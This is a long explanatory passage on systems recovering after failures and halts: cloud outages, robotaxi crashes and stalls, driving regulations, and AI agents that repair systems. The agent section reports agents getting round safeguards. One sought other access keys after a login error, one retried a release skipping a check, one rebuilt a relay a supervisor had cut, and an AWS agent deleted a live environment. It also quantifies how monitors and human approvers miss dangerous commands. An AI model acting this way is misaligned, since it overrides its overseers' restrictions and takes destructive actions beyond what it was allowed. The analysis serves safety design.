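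Other recovery systems failed because they depended on something that was broken. Redshift, a data analysis service, automatically tried to replace servers whose credentials had expired, but no replacements could start. The stalled jobs kept customers from using their databases, in some cases until 4:05 a.m. the next day. AWS's support site did fail over to another region, but then blocked legitimate users. Its designers had planned for the account system failing to respond, but it responded with wrong information instead. The check did not cover data that was plausible but wrong, as with the incorrect airspeeds that agreed with each other on Air France 447.

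AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide, and said it would fix the race and add protections against wrong plans before turning them back on. It also announced three other changes:

- a limit on how much capacity one load balancer can remove when failed health checks trigger a failover;
- tests of the server manager's recovery process at scale;
- a limit on incoming work in EC2's network systems, based on the length of the queue.

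DynamoDB engineer Craig Howard gave a more detailed account at an AWS conference later that year. According to *AWS re:Invent 2025*, a summary of his talk, the race involved all three Enactors and unusual delays in obtaining a lock, which is meant to stop two programs from changing the same thing at once. *AWS re:Invent talk on their Oct 25 incident* (2025), a blog post, calls the talk the most insightful account of an outage that AWS has published and notes that technology meant to improve reliability contributed to the failure.

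### Overload that outlasts its cause

The server manager stayed overloaded after DynamoDB had recovered. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) named this pattern a *metastable failure*, in which a temporary trigger overloads a system and the system's own reaction keeps it overloaded after the trigger has gone. The reaction is often a retry, in which a program that gets no reply in time sends its request again. This helps if a message was lost but adds work if the server is already behind.

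*Metastable Failures in the Wild*, a 2022 conference presentation by Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, gives the example of a service that can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 700. Interference from other programs then cuts its capacity to 600. The queue grows by 100 requests a second, so after a minute a new request waits ten seconds. If users' programs give up after five seconds and each tries once more, the load doubles to 1,400.

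| Stage | Capacity per second | New requests | Retries | Total load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1,000 | 700 | 0 | 700 |
| Interference | 600 | 700 | up to 700 | up to 1,400 |
| Interference ends | 1,000 | 700 | 700 | 1,400 |
| Operators turn away some requests | 1,000 | 450 | up to 450 | up to 900 |
| Queue has cleared | 1,000 | 700 | 0 | 700 |

In the third row, the original problem has gone, but the service is still overloaded and spends much of its time on requests whose senders have already given up. To restore the service, operators must cut new requests to below 500 a second so that it can handle every request and retry. Once the queue has cleared, they can allow the full 700 a second again.

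A system's safe load is generally its normal capacity divided by the largest factor by which its own reactions can multiply the work. Operators often run above that level because it is cheaper. Huang and colleagues give the example of a database that can handle 300 requests a second. If a cache, a fast store of recent answers, handles 90% of requests, the service can take 3,000 a second. If the cache fails at that load, the database receives ten times the requests it can handle, and its replies come too late to refill the cache.

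One study searched hundreds of public incident reports and examined 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations. At least four of AWS's 15 major outages in the previous decade were metastable failures. Retries sustained more than half of the failures studied, and operators usually had to reduce the load to end them. Public reports often lack detail, so some classifications are uncertain, and the sample favours severe outages. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) describes such failures as rare overall but surprisingly common among widely reported cloud outages.

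### Spacing and capping retries

A common remedy, called *exponential backoff*, is to double the wait after each failed attempt. With waits of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds, a program sends four retries in 15 seconds instead of the 15 it would send at one a second. Adding a random delay keeps thousands of programs from retrying at the same time, as it does for solar inverters.

Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, tested retry rules on a simulated server that could process 35 requests per time step and normally received 30. Unanswered requests were retried every four steps. The server recovered from a small surge, but after a larger one the backlog kept growing even though new requests had returned to 30 per step. Exponential backoff removed the problem, as did answering new requests before retries, which avoids the extra waiting that backoff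 imposes.

They add that limiting the number of retries does not by itself remove the danger, which fits the arithmetic above. A limit of two retries can still triple the work, which lowers the safe load of a service with a capacity of 1,000 requests a second to 333. The service would be safe at 700 new requests a second only if retries added less than 43% to the load. A cap on retries as a share of all traffic can guarantee that, but an ordinary limit of one or two per request can't.

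### Trying one request first

A program can also use a *circuit breaker*, named after the electrical device, to stop calling a failing service for a while. After a set number of failures, the breaker blocks further requests, waits, and then lets a single trial request through. If the trial succeeds, normal traffic resumes, and if not, the wait starts again. A software breaker risks only one request to test whether the service has recovered, whereas a simple recloser has to put the full current back into a line to find out whether the fault has gone.

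A server that can answer one request may not be able to answer 700 a second, so traffic should return in steps. AWS's engineers did this by hand for EC2, starting to relax their limits on requests at 11:23 a.m. and finishing more than two hours later.

Repaired machines need a tougher test before they return to service. Beam's engineers test each one for 2 to 2.5 hours, straining its processors and connections. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a similar validation for replacement machines in another AI training system. Testing a machine with eight processors for 2.5 hours uses 20 processor-hours, while a one-hour restart of a run on 6,144 processors can waste up to about 6,000. The test could therefore save as much processor time as it uses by catching one bad machine in 300.

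Returning equipment to service too early can affect customers directly. GitHub (2025) reports that in October 2025 a network device went back into production before its repairs were complete. The device lost a significant share of its traffic, and up to 7.3% of requests from other programs failed.

### Limiting how much automation may remove

Suppose the service in the retry example runs on ten servers that can each handle 100 requests a second. It can lose three and still handle its load of 700 requests a second. If faulty health checks remove a fourth, capacity falls to 600, which is how the overload in the example began. A sensible rule would let software remove up to three servers and then alert a person.

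If four servers really were broken, this rule would leave one of them in service, and about one request in seven would fail. That is usually better than a collapse, but it may be worse if the broken server corrupts data instead of just failing to reply. The limit should therefore depend on the kind of fault the check detects.

The order of removal and replacement also matters. Farahbakhsh and colleagues analyse an incident at a gaming platform with hundreds of millions of users. After some servers crashed, the others became so busy that they stopped sending the regular signals that show they are working. The cluster manager put these servers to sleep and woke replacements. Sleep took effect at once but waking took longer, so the few servers still running became overloaded and stopped sending signals too. By the time the replacements were ready, they faced the same overload. The cycle continued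 even after the crashed servers had recovered.

In their redesign, the manager keeps an unresponsive server running until its replacement is awake, and if no replacement is available, it keeps trying. The delay before sleep must be longer than the waking time plus the time the manager waits for a missing signal. If waking takes 60 seconds and the manager waits 10 seconds for a signal, it must delay sleep by more than 70 seconds. They prove that this version recovers, assuming that crashes eventually stop and that overload ends as soon as enough servers are active. The proof is about a model of the incident, so it does not show how the design would perform on the real platform.

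People can also take too many servers offline. In 2017 an AWS employee investigating a slow billing system mistyped a command and removed far more servers than intended, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* (2017). A limit that applies only to automatic actions would not have prevented this, so the tool that removes servers should enforce the limit on every command, whether it comes from a person or from software.

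### A manual switch that works during an outage

When these limits fail, someone has to be able to stop the automation. Switching off automatic failover for load balancers worked at AWS, but engineers did it 2 hours and 44 minutes after monitoring detected the problem. A procedure specifying when to switch it off might have saved much of that time.

The switch must not depend on the system it is supposed to restore. During the 2025 outage, AWS's engineers had to repair some internal tools, which took until 1:15 a.m., before they could make further progress. GitHub had a milder version of this problem in 2018. Its explanation to users was delayed because it published updates through its own website-building service, which it had paused to protect data.

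Switching automation off also creates work for people. AWS says services like DynamoDB maintain hundreds of thousands of address records, which need frequent changes as equipment fails or new capacity arrives. Staff need to know which changes they can make by hand, how long they can keep up, and what conditions must be met before they turn the automation back on. After its own outage, GitHub started causing failures deliberately so its engineers could learn how its systems and recovery procedures behaved before the next real failure.

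## Driverless cars: moving again after a crash or a blackout

A cloud operator can often take a broken server out of service without customers noticing, but a driverless car that stops in the street may block traffic or a fire engine, so stopping is only sometimes safe. Two events in San Francisco show the risks of moving again too soon and of waiting for a person. In October 2023 a car from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath it. In December 2025 cars from Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, blocked streets while they waited for remote staff during a power cut.

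### Why the Cruise car moved again

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a Nissan driver hit a woman who was crossing against the signal. The impact threw her into the next lane, in front of an empty Cruise car, which braked too late and ran over her. Cruise (2024) published two investigations, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel into how the company dealt with regulators and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent into how the car behaved. Koopman (2024) merged their findings into one timeline in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*.

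| Seconds after the car hit her | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The front bumper hits her at 18.6 mph, but the software records a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her |
| Within 5 | Remote staff in Arizona connect to the car |
| 5.8 | The software detects a fault in the car's movement and begins a stop |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good, about 20 feet farther on |

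The car stood still for about a twentieth of a second, and the driving software technically kept control authority throughout. But the designers still had to decide, as with a stopped factory machine, whether the car could move again before a person had checked.

Cruise's software chose how to respond to a collision based on the kind of object involved, the part of the car that was hit and the likely severity. In this case, a side impact led the car to pull over to the outermost lane, whereas a frontal impact would have led to an emergency stop.

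Exponent found two errors behind the movement:

- **The position of the impact:** The software worked this out from its last tracking data before the collision. The laser sensors it relied on could detect only the woman's raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane, so it placed her beside the car.
- **The map:** The car was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there. But the map had the wrong label for the edge of the lane, so the software did not accept the car's position as a place to stop.

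The software had also stopped classifying the woman as a pedestrian, but this did not change its response because it was designed to treat any unidentified object as a person. That default allowed for uncertainty about what the car had hit, but the mistake was about where she was.

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the incident. A camera on the left side showed the woman's legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not identify or track them. The car stopped only because her body resisted its motion and one wheel turned at a different speed from the others, which put the software into a latched fault state meant for malfunctions. Otherwise, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet.

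Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. But an alert driver would have noticed the impact and checked what had happened before driving on.

### Could remote staff have stopped it?

When the remote staff connected, the car was already pulling over. One of them later told Cruise that the pedestrian had been flung onto the hood and that "you could see and hear the bumps". Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that a car should wait briefly for remote help after a collision, even if it blocks traffic. He suggests that earlier public criticism of robotaxis for blocking streets may have influenced Cruise's design.

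The decision model supports him, at least with these made-up figures. If the wait holds up 20 people for 30 seconds each and their time is worth $30 an hour, the delay costs $5. If dragging someone does $1,000,000 of harm and remote staff would catch half of such cases, the wait is worthwhile when more than one pullover in 100,000 would drag someone. A much longer wait, or an ambulance behind the car, would raise that threshold.

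Remote staff may miss more than a few cases. Cruise first rated this crash as minor because its remote staff had described it that way, and took two hours to raise the rating. But someone approving a pullover would only have needed to judge whether a person might be near the wheels, not how serious the crash was.

Review after the event also went badly. The remote staff knew about the dragging, but this information did not reach Cruise's crisis managers that night. At 3:45 a.m., more than six hours after the crash, an engineer worked out from the remote centre's data that the dragging had happened and told colleagues. But Cruise's press staff kept telling reporters into the afternoon that the car had stopped immediately after the impact.

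More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met regulators that day. Quinn Emanuel found that staff played or tried to play the full video but did not point out the dragging, and that poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing it. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) maintains that the video it was shown ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned of the second movement from another agency. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October.

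### What the recall changed

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covers 950 copies of the driving software. The updated software would have kept the car stationary after the collision on 2 October. Cruise estimated that without the update, a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. If 950 cars each drove 100 miles a day, such a collision could happen every three and a half months to three years. Cruise's chief executive reportedly called the crash extremely rare, which is fair for any one car but less so for a growing fleet.

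The update reached Cruise's supervised test cars first. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closes the US road safety regulator's investigation, notes that Cruise has since ceased operating. There is therefore little evidence about the drawbacks of the more cautious rule, such as how often it would have left cars blocking a lane after a harmless bump.

### The Waymo blackout

Waiting for remote staff causes more trouble when hundreds of cars do it at once. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and darkened its traffic signals. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes ask remote staff for confirmation before proceeding. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but their requests came in a spike, and the backlog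 left some cars waiting in already congested streets.

ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* reports that Waymo's cars made nearly 1,600 stops of two minutes or more, according to company data that officials cited at a city hearing in March 2026. *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, from the county transport authority (SFCTA), says that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but this is probably a misreading. Jacobs, in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*, puts the company's Bay Area fleet at more than 800 cars, so many of them must have stopped more than once.

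By either count, the cars made about one long stop for every four or five dark signals they crossed, although gridlock may have caused some of the stops. In at least 63 cases, someone had to come and move the car. SFCTA adds that at least three cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

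Mass Transit's *CA* (2026) quotes text messages between the mayor, Daniel Lurie, and Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana. At 5:46 p.m. Lurie told her that a car was blocking a fire engine. Waymo paused its service at 6 p.m., but Lurie apparently did not learn of the pause until later. At 8:24 p.m. Mawakana wrote that the reported locations were clear, and then confirmed that all cars had pulled over or were heading back to base.

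Like the cars, city dispatchers trying to clear the streets had to wait for Waymo's staff. They called the company's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and KTVU's *Waymo response during storms topic of San Francisco hearing* reports that one call was on hold for 53 minutes.

CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* offers another explanation, that the cars lost contact with Waymo when the mobile network failed. This may have happened to some of them, but it is unlikely to be the main cause. Waymo told the hearing that requests had overwhelmed its staff, so those requests must have reached them.

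### How a review queue grows

These figures are illustrative and do not come from Waymo. Suppose 20 reviewers each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can clear 40 a minute. On a normal day, an average of ten requests arrive each minute, and the reviewers are busy a quarter of the time. If the requests are independent, the number per minute has a standard deviation of about three (the square root of ten), so more than 40 would almost never arrive in one minute.

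Then a blackout raises the rate to 100 a minute, and the backlog grows by 60 every minute.

| Minutes since the blackout | Requests received | Requests cleared | Backlog | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 500 | 200 | 300 | 7.5 minutes |
| 10 | 1,000 | 400 | 600 | 15 minutes |
| 20 | 2,000 | 800 | 1,200 | 30 minutes |

If requests fell back to ten a minute after the first ten minutes, the reviewers would need another 20 minutes to clear the backlog of 600. In a real fleet, the backlog would grow more slowly because a car already waiting does not need to send another request. Even so, a backlog of 600 in a fleet of 800 means that three-quarters of the cars are stopped.

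A review team with plenty of spare time for independent faults can fail within minutes when one cause stops many cars. Solar inverters cause a similar problem for a power grid when they reconnect simultaneously. In the decision model, *D* varies between requests because it depends on how many other cars are waiting. A 30-second wait at a junction does little harm, but a 15-minute wait can hold up an ambulance. If reviewers hurry, *r* may also fall.

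According to CBS News, Waymo has about 70 remote staff on duty at any time for its entire fleet. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports a fleet of more than 2,500 cars, which works out to about 36 cars for each person on duty.

If the 7,000 crossings were spread evenly over four hours, they came at about 29 a minute. Even if every crossing had prompted a request, 70 people could have kept up as long as each request took less than 2.4 minutes. Requests therefore probably came in bursts or took longer than that, which is plausible at a gridlocked junction. The staff also had to look after cars in other cities.

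### More reviewers or fewer requests

Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told Cyprus Mail that the federal government should require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. In the illustration, 50 reviewers could keep up with requests during the blackout, but only about five would be busy at a time on a normal day. The company could also keep up by letting the software settle 60% of the requests without a person.

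Waymo chose to reduce the number of confirmation requests. It says it introduced the confirmation rule out of caution when it had few cars, and that the rule worked in smaller outages. After the blackout, it began sending its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark signals "more decisively". In effect, this replaces many separate approvals with one general decision about how to drive during an outage.

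The change makes sense because a known power cut explains why a signal is dark, leaving a reviewer less to add. But it doesn't establish whether a particular junction is clear or whether a police officer is directing traffic there, so the car has to rely more on its own sensors. Judging what safety this gives up would require knowing how often remote staff told a car to wait, and Waymo's account doesn't include that figure or the total number of requests. In January 2026 its lawyer declined to tell a state hearing how many cars had stalled because of the delays, calling the number a trade secret, according to SFist's *Waymo Safety Concerns During Emergencies Being Discussed In SF Hearing* (2026).

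Koopman wants regulators to demand proof that the cars can also handle an earthquake. This is a good point because the update addresses only one of the causes that can stop many cars at once. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that, after gridlock involving Waymo cars on the Fourth of July, Lurie asked California for statewide standards for emergencies and major events. Later that month, Pho's *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (2026) described proposed federal standards meant to keep robotaxis from blocking emergency crews.

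*Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that in November 2026 several cars caused traffic jams because they could not get through flooded streets. Waymo then paused its service. It paused again the following week, this time before the storms arrived and for an indefinite period, according to *Monday Morning Headlines* (Barmann, 2026).

Pausing the service early prevents a queue from forming, much as turning away requests does for an overloaded server. One person makes a single decision for the whole fleet while the cars can still reach a depot. The drawback is that nobody can book a ride, possibly for days, even on streets that never flood. A narrower option is to keep the cars out of particular places. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, which summarises a Fast Company investigation, reports that San Francisco uses virtual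 boundaries to keep robotaxis away from large events.

### When a driver is in the car

If a blackout stops 800 cars that have drivers, each driver can decide whether their own car should move again. Rules for these cars can therefore require a deliberate human act before the car moves, without creating a queue of cars waiting for review.

The main international example is UN Regulation 157, which has been in force since January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake on motorway-type roads while the driver remains available to take over. As first adopted, the regulation has different rules for the system's return to operation depending on why it stopped or gave up control.

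| Situation | How the system may return |
|---|---|
| The driver has just started the car | It stays off until the driver deliberately switches it on |
| The driver takes the wheel and overrides it | It switches off, and the driver must switch it on again |
| It brakes to a standstill to avoid a collision, and the danger passes | It stays on and may drive off by itself |
| The driver does not respond to a request to take over, so it stops the car | It switches off, and the driver must restart the vehicle before using it again |

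Under the override rule, a driver who lets go of the wheel after an override does not hand control back to the automated system. In the original Boeing 737 MAX design, by contrast, MCAS could resume after the pilots released the trim switches.

The regulation is strictest when the driver has failed to respond, presumably because the driver may be asleep or ill. Restarting the vehicle takes more effort than pressing a button and is harder to do by reflex. But after emergency braking, the system may resume by itself. This is sensible on a motorway, where traffic from behind could hit a stationary car and the driver is still there to intervene. It would be a poor rule after a collision, as the Cruise crash showed.

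GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* lists amendments in force since January 2023. They raised the maximum speed from 60 to 130 km/h and added provisions on lane changes and on the manoeuvre that stops the car when the driver does not respond.

Switching the system off may not return full control to the driver. According to GlobalAutoRegs, two industry associations, CLEPA and OICA, submitted a proposal in 2021 on whether other functions that steer or control speed may come on automatically after lane keeping has switched off. Such a function could help a driver who is slow to take over, but a driver who believes the automation is off could misread what the car does next. Woods and Sarter found this kind of mode error among pilots.

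The newer *UN Regulation No 171* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2024) covers driver control assistance systems, which help with steering and speed while the driver remains responsible. Like Regulation 157, it assumes a driver in the car. A robotaxi has only its software and remote staff, so its operator has to decide in advance after which kinds of stop the software may move the car again by itself, and how many cars may be waiting for a person at the same time.

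## AI agents that repair systems and resume after being stopped

An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans a task and carries it out with software tools. Unlike a stopped robotaxi, which can choose only among responses its designers programmed, such as pulling over or waiting for remote staff, an agent can write its own repair. It may therefore restore a function in a way nobody programmed, even if a person switched that function off on purpose. Companies have mostly relied on human approval to prevent this, but in one large test people stopped fewer than one in seven dangerous commands.

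### Repairs that nobody listed

The repair software in Facebook's data centres had a short list of actions, such as restarting a port, so engineers could review them all and decide beforehand which were safe. An agent with a command line can combine thousands of commands in any order, so engineers have no such list to review.

This makes agents useful for faults that nobody foresaw. It also means that when one route fails, the agent tries another. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published examples from its own staff's use of Claude Code, its programming agent. In one example, from *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a report failed to upload to an internal drive, so the agent tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, but an automatic check blocked the attempt. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that retried a software release after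 it failed a preliminary check, this time with an option that skips the check. Another agent got a login error and began searching the machine's settings for other access keys.

Each of these steps would have removed the obstacle, but in the last two cases the obstacle was a safeguard. Anthropic calls such behaviour overeager, meaning that the agent pursues the user's goal but goes further than the user authorised. The behaviour is hard to tell from competent problem-solving because it requires no hostile intent.

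### The link that a supervisor cut

Han and Boyle (2026), in *From Emergence to Reversibility*, describe an example in which a group of agents runs a delivery service. Planners issue routes, checkers verify them, dispatchers send out vehicles, and repair agents maintain the communication links, or relays. A supervisor cuts a relay to stop certain deliveries. The repair agent detects only a broken link and, as it was assigned to do, builds a replacement. The deliveries resume even though the original relay is still off.

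When a supervisor stops a system by cutting a relay, a repair agent cannot distinguish the cut from a fault unless designers add a label that marks it as deliberate. Better sensors would not help, because they would only confirm that the link is down. In a factory, a worker's personal lock on an open gate serves as such a label, since everyone who sees it knows the gate is open for a reason.

Han and Boyle propose two tests that a repair must pass:

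1. Whoever now holds the authority to restrict and restore the activity must approve the repair.
2. After the repair, the risk of the prohibited effect must stay below a set ceiling, and useful service must stay above a set floor.

The second test is needed because a supervisor may approve a repair without knowing what else it makes possible. Suppose the ceiling is a 1% chance of a vehicle entering a closed region, and the floor is 90% of normal deliveries elsewhere. A new relay that restores 99% of deliveries but carries a 20% risk exceeds the ceiling. Leaving the relay cut removes the risk, but if deliveries elsewhere drop to 60%, they fall below the floor. Someone then has to find a third option or openly decide to change one of the limits.

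Han and Boyle suggest a design in which repair agents only propose repairs. A separate supervisory process, which the agents cannot modify, applies a repair only if the repair keeps existing restrictions in force.

A restriction can also lose its effect before anyone repairs anything. Suppose the supervisor closes a region by withholding new routes to it. This works while every dispatch needs a new route, but the checkers have learned to keep verified routes for reuse. Dispatchers can get old routes from them, so vehicles keep entering the region. The problem comes to light only when someone tries to close a region, because normal monitoring shows faster deliveries and every agent staying within its role.

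The remedy is to control the outcome instead of one route to it. For example, a gate on the interface that sends out vehicles could reject any request without a current authorisation for its region. The supervisor should test the gate before the old control stops working. Han and Boyle concede that the gate is easy to add once someone knows about the bypass, but that the bypass is hard to foresee. They suggest keeping a written record for each control that lists its assumptions and the changes, such as a new relay, that should trigger a new check.

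Han and Boyle also propose separating the right to restrict from the right to restore. A pre-approved restriction would take effect at once and people would review it later, while restoring the activity would require new evidence and independent approval. Approvals from before the restriction would no longer count. Factories already work this way. Anyone nearby may press the emergency stop, but a restart requires a check and two deliberate acts. The idea is untested for agents. The paper is a research agenda and reports no experiments, but it outlines one that would copy a group of agents from a shared history, vary what each copy remembers and delegates, give all of them the same restriction, and count how often the prohibited effect continues.

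### A reported outage at AWS

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that an AI agent had caused an outage at Amazon's cloud division, AWS. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, which summarises the report, AWS engineers let the company's Kiro coding tool change a live system in mid-December 2025. The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let an agent resolve an issue without intervention in at least two outages, and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

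Deleting and recreating a component is an accepted repair in cloud computing. If one of ten identical servers misbehaves, replacing it clears the fault whatever the cause, while the other nine carry the load. The same repair is dangerous when nothing else can do the work during the rebuild, or when the rebuild may fail. A fixed recovery script would normally apply it only to equipment that engineers had marked as disposable, but an agent has to work out for itself whether the equipment is disposable.

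Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI, and that the same problem could occur with any developer tool or manual action. The disruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of 39 regions, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. The company said the claim that a second event had affected AWS was entirely false. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that the agent had deleted the environment.

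The two accounts of the December outage are more compatible than they seem. Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. The newspaper reported that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers using them, and that the change went ahead without the second person's approval that AWS normally required. Amazon is right that an engineer with that role could have deleted the environment by hand. But access rules written for people rely partly on people hesitating before they delete a live system, which an agent may not do.

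Amazon responded by requiring peer review for access to live systems. The decision model makes this an easy choice for a service like Cost Explorer, since customers can wait a few hours for a spending report and *D* is small. Jacobs, in *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages*, adds that AWS introduced extra staff training and had reportedly set a goal for 80% of its developers to use AI coding tools at least weekly. Peers have more changes to review as developers use these tools more.

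Another Amazon team lets its agent diagnose faults but leaves the repair decision to a person. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an alarm at 2:33 on a Sunday morning, when responses from an AI model were stalling. Within 14 minutes the agent had posted a diagnosis and a recommended next step, and the engineer on call decided what to do. The agent only read information in 96.9% of its tool calls. This arrangement shortens the wait for a person without giving the agent full control over repairs. Its weakness is the one Bainbridge identified, because the engineer judges the agent's conclusion mostly on evidence the agent selected.

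### What permission settings allow

The Kiro dispute depended on what a role permitted, which can be hard to tell from the name of a setting. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) measured this for the coding agents Codex (OpenAI), Gemini CLI (Google) and OpenCode. It measured how much each configuration made possible and how many parties had to take part, but not how often agents overstepped their authority.

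The researchers listed 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project or reading a credentials file. For each outcome in each of 13 configurations, they identified the smallest group that could cause it. The group could include the agent, the human user and, in some configurations, a second AI model that reviews the agent's actions.

| Configuration | Possible outcomes (of 599) | Possible for the agent alone | Average parties needed |
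|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, asking for approval | 597 | 318 | 1.47 |
| Codex, Full Access | 599 | 599 | 1.00 |
| OpenCode, Build | 537 | 537 | 1.00 |
| OpenCode, Plan | 537 | 537 | 1.00 |
| Gemini CLI, Default | 552 | 79 | 1.86 |
| Gemini CLI, Default with model review | 552 | 11 | 2.84 |
| Gemini CLI, Yolo | 552 | 545 | 1.01 |

Full Access in Codex mostly lets the agent do alone what previously needed a second party's approval. It adds only two new outcomes.

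OpenCode's Plan setting has the same flaw as the delivery service's withheld routes. It stops the main agent from using the ordinary file editor, but the agent can still change the same files from the command line or hand the job to another agent. Plan and Build therefore allow the same 537 outcomes. Gemini CLI's Plan setting removes the command line, which leaves only 76 outcomes.

Adding agents does not necessarily add a check. An assistant that Codex creates to help with a task has the same authority as Codex, so either can act alone. Chen and colleagues call this replication of authority, as opposed to separation, in which an outcome needs both parties. A company that counts its agents could easily mistake replication for separation.

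The averages give every outcome equal weight, although some would do far more damage than others. They also count a reviewer as a full participant, no matter how carelessly that reviewer approves. Codex needs a user's approval for 279 outcomes in its asking mode, and how much this protects depends on how users respond to the prompt.

### How people answer permission prompts

Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and in August 2026 put the figure at 97%. These high rates alone do not prove that users are careless, because most commands are safe and a perfect reviewer would approve most of them too.

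To find out how many dangerous commands people catch, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Anthropic then gave the same commands to a classifier, an AI model that decides whether to allow each action.

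| | Testers refused | Testers approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers' catch rate, *r* in the decision model, was about 0.14. It was 0.17 early in a session and fell to about 0.05 after 50 or more prompts, which matches the weaker of the two reviewers imagined in the first section. People caught six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier let through (the bottom row of the counts). Adding a person behind the classifier would therefore have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

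Anthropic sells the product that the study favours, and the testers worked in an artificial environment where they had nothing of their own to lose. An engineer protecting a company's main database would probably do better than 13.6%. Many real users, however, avoid permission prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created rules that let shell commands run without a prompt, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips all permission prompts. These users resemble the factory workers who disable a safety guard because it stops the machine too often.

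Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work. A plan arrives once and describes the whole job, so users have something substantial to consider and time to consider it. Some of these rejections must be matters of taste, so the figure doesn't measure how often users catch mistakes, but it suggests that people give more attention to a few substantial decisions than to a hundred small ones.

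An organisation could also monitor its reviewers. In *Making Agents More Consistent*, Weber and Taneja (2026) propose recording how long each reviewer takes, how often they refuse and how often they open the evidence. If approvals take seconds, nobody opens the evidence and a quarter passes without a refusal, their system would stop letting new automated procedures run unsupervised. Short times and unopened evidence are good warning signs. A lack of refusals is a weaker one, because a careful reviewer who received only sound requests would also refuse none. Occasionally planting a dangerous request, as the Anthropic study did, would distinguish careless reviewers from careful ones.

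### Automatic checks in place of prompts

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, so that Claude Code no longer asks users about every action. In October, the company announced the same change for most of its Claude apps.

In auto mode, the agent can read files and make edits inside the project, which users can review and undo, without the classifier's approval. The classifier judges nearly everything else. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, which could otherwise lead it to a bad decision. Its fast first stage errs towards blocking, and a slower second stage re-examines the actions that the first one flagged. In a test on 10,000 real actions, the second stage reduced wrongly blocked actions from 8.5% to 0.4%.

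The full classifier's weak point was authorisation. In an earlier test on 52 real overeager actions, it missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had identified the danger but treated something the user said as consent. For example, a request to "clean up" a set of changes does not authorise overwriting a shared history. The repair agent in the delivery example fails in a similar way, because it never finds out whether anyone wants the link restored.

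When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way without working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and a person takes over. If no person is present, the program ends. This is a lockout. The 20-block limit covers scattered failures that might not trigger the radio transmitter's three-in-20-seconds rule.

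The agent may still try several routes to the same result before the lockout. For any check, the miss rate for single actions understates the chance that an agent that keeps trying will get through. If the classifier missed 17% of attempts independently, the chance that at least one of three would get through would be 1 − 0.83³, or 43%. That probably overstates the danger, because similar attempts tend to get similar verdicts and a well-behaved agent gives up sooner.

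Auto mode also had a lower rate of serious harm in flagged sessions from real use. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These sessions were not a random sample, and users chose their own mode, so the true difference could be larger or smaller. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

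### Two rules for resuming after a halt

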